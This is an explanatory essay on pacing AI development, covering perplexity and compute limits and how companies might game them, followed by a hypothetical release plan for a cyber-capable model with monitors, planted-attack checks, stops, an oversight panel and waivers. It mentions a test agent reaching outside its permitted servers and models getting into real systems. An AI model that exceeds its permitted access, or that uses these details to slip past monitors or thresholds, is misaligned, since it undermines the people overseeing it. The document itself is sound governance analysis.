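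In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could game the measure. As an extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had chosen an unusual training objective for good reasons or to make its score look worse.

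Larsen and colleagues also worry that discoveries could pile up during a slowdown and produce a sudden jump in ability once the limit was relaxed or one company broke it. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because a temporary delay gives people more time and companies might lift the limits only gradually. They think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write an acceptable safety case. That seems right, since a company has more control over its arguments than over its score on someone else's text.

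Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. The study covered 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used each model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the same perplexity, scores rose about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On these figures, a limit would cut the pace of progress roughly in half.

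Ivanov presents this as the most a limit could achieve, and the confidence interval is wide, with progress continuing at between 35% and 75% of its former pace. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the models in the study came from companies that were free to improve pretraining, while companies facing a limit would move money and staff to whatever it didn't cover. The results may also not apply to the leading closed models.

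Regulators could instead limit the effort that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, classify it by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the totals. In one illustration, the share of computing power used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half goes to serving customers.

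An allowance for capabilities research avoids the need to measure ability, but someone must decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work, so they prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but then safety research would use up the same allowance. Dean and Larsen admit that basic auditing wouldn't withstand determined cheating, though they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. A company could also switch its computers back to capabilities research very quickly when a slowdown ended.

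Neither measure looks reliable enough to use alone. Banking law treats a bank as undercapitalised if it fails any one of several ratios. An AI limit could work the same way, with perplexity, capability tests and computing effort each able to trigger a review. A company that gamed perplexity by shifting to reinforcement learning would then be more likely to reach one of the other limits.

### A plan for a model with cyber abilities

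Suppose a company is preparing to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Testers give it 40 well-defended computer systems, sealed off from the internet, and count how many it breaks into without human help. The company sets its threshold at 10. It expects the score to rise by one system a month, assesses its models every three months, and thinks outsiders with better tools might get the model to break into two more. The alert level is therefore 10 − 3 − 2 = 5.

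| Term | What the company agrees to |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 10 of the 40 systems, or evidence of similar ability from real use |
| Alert level | 5 of the 40. Only vetted customers get access, and staff start building stronger safeguards |
| Monitored signals | An agent tries to enter a system without permission; monitoring misses more than 10 of 100 planted attacks in a week; an outside organisation credibly reports an attack that used the model |
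| Time limits | Automatic cut-off of the agent within a minute; staff review within 30 minutes of any signal; notice to anyone affected within 24 hours; a ruling within 14 days |
| Default action | After a signal, the activity concerned stops for 14 days unless staff prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the threshold, release and ordinary internal use stop until safeguards are adequate |
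| Decision-maker | An outside panel of five with full access to records. It can end or extend a stop. The chief executive can order one but can't end it |
| Waiver | The panel may relax limits on customers' use for 60 days if a rival sells a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards. The rules on containing the company's own agents stay in force |
| Review date | Every six months. The company can't loosen the plan while a stop is in force |

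The alert level also protects against a dangerous model scoring low by chance. A model that could break into a quarter of all such systems would score 10 on average. Assuming each attempt is independent, it would score below 10 in a single round of tests about 44% of the time, so it might well avoid the full stop. It would score below 5, and so avoid the alert, less than 2% of the time.

A weekly check with planted attacks tests whether the monitoring software still works. Software that catches 95% of attacks would fail the check about 1% of the time, while software that had deteriorated to catching 80% would fail it 99% of the time.

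The 14-day limit on a stop pauses whenever the panel is waiting for information, so that the company can't wait out the stop by withholding records. The panel also needs a source of authority the company can't easily withdraw. Writing its role into the framework that California requires the company to follow would help, but the state's fines are too small to deter a large developer for long. A law giving the panel its powers directly would be much stronger.

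### Running the plan

An agent in testing tries to log in to a server outside its permitted range. Software cuts the agent off within a minute. Staff can't prove within half an hour that the attempt was harmless, so testing stops, but customers can still use the version already on sale. On the fourth day, the panel establishes that a contractor set up the server for the test and forgot to add it to the permitted list, so it allows testing to resume.

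The company has lost four days of testing to this false alarm. With ten a year it would lose 40 days, and it would soon want a less sensitive alarm. Under the plan, it has to wait for the next review to change the alarm, but it can fix the contractor's lists immediately, which is the better remedy. The panel still has to check who owned the server, because a similar mistake let Anthropic's models into real systems.

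Now suppose the model scores 4, just below the alert level, and the company releases it to everyone. Seven weeks later, a maker of factory equipment reports that criminals have used the model to find a flaw in its controllers. None of the 40 test systems was a factory controller. The company blocks hacking-related requests but lets hospitals and other customers keep using the model for everything else. The next day, it warns other equipment makers. The panel rules that the model has met the threshold through real use, so the company must withdraw it until it has better safeguards. The company also adds controllers to the test for the next model.

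The plan has limited the damage, but it can't undo seven weeks of attacks. Starting with a small group of customers might have revealed the problem sooner. If one customer in 1,000 would expose the ability in a given month, a month's trial with 500 customers would have a 39% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The real chance would probably be lower, because a vetted group is unlikely to include the criminals who look for such flaws.

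The withdrawal also shows a flaw in the plan. Hospitals that depend on the model have to stop using it because of an ability they never wanted. Officials and customers would press the panel, which might give in and accept weak safeguards. The company could reduce that pressure by keeping an older model available as a replacement. This would be worth adding to the plan at the first review.

A rival's release is the hardest case. Suppose a later model scores 12, and while the company is still building safeguards, a rival releases a similar product with almost none. When the company asks for a waiver, the panel buys access to the rival's model and runs the same test, which takes a week. If that model scores 6, the panel refuses. If it scores 11, keeping the company's model off the market protects people much less, because attackers already have a substitute. The panel might first give access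 to security teams finding and repairing flaws, then allow wider use for the rest of the 60 days, with filters still blocking the most dangerous requests.

The company still contains its own agents in the same way. Another firm's release may make it less useful to deny hackers a tool, but it doesn't make the company's agents less likely to break into someone else's network.

When the 60 days end, the panel has to decide whether to renew the waiver. By then, customers may have built products on the model, and ending their access will be harder than refusing it at the start would have been. If the rival keeps releasing stronger models with few safeguards, the panel could renew one waiver after another until the threshold no longer restricted the company's sales. The panel has no power over the rival, so only a rule that covered both companies could prevent this.
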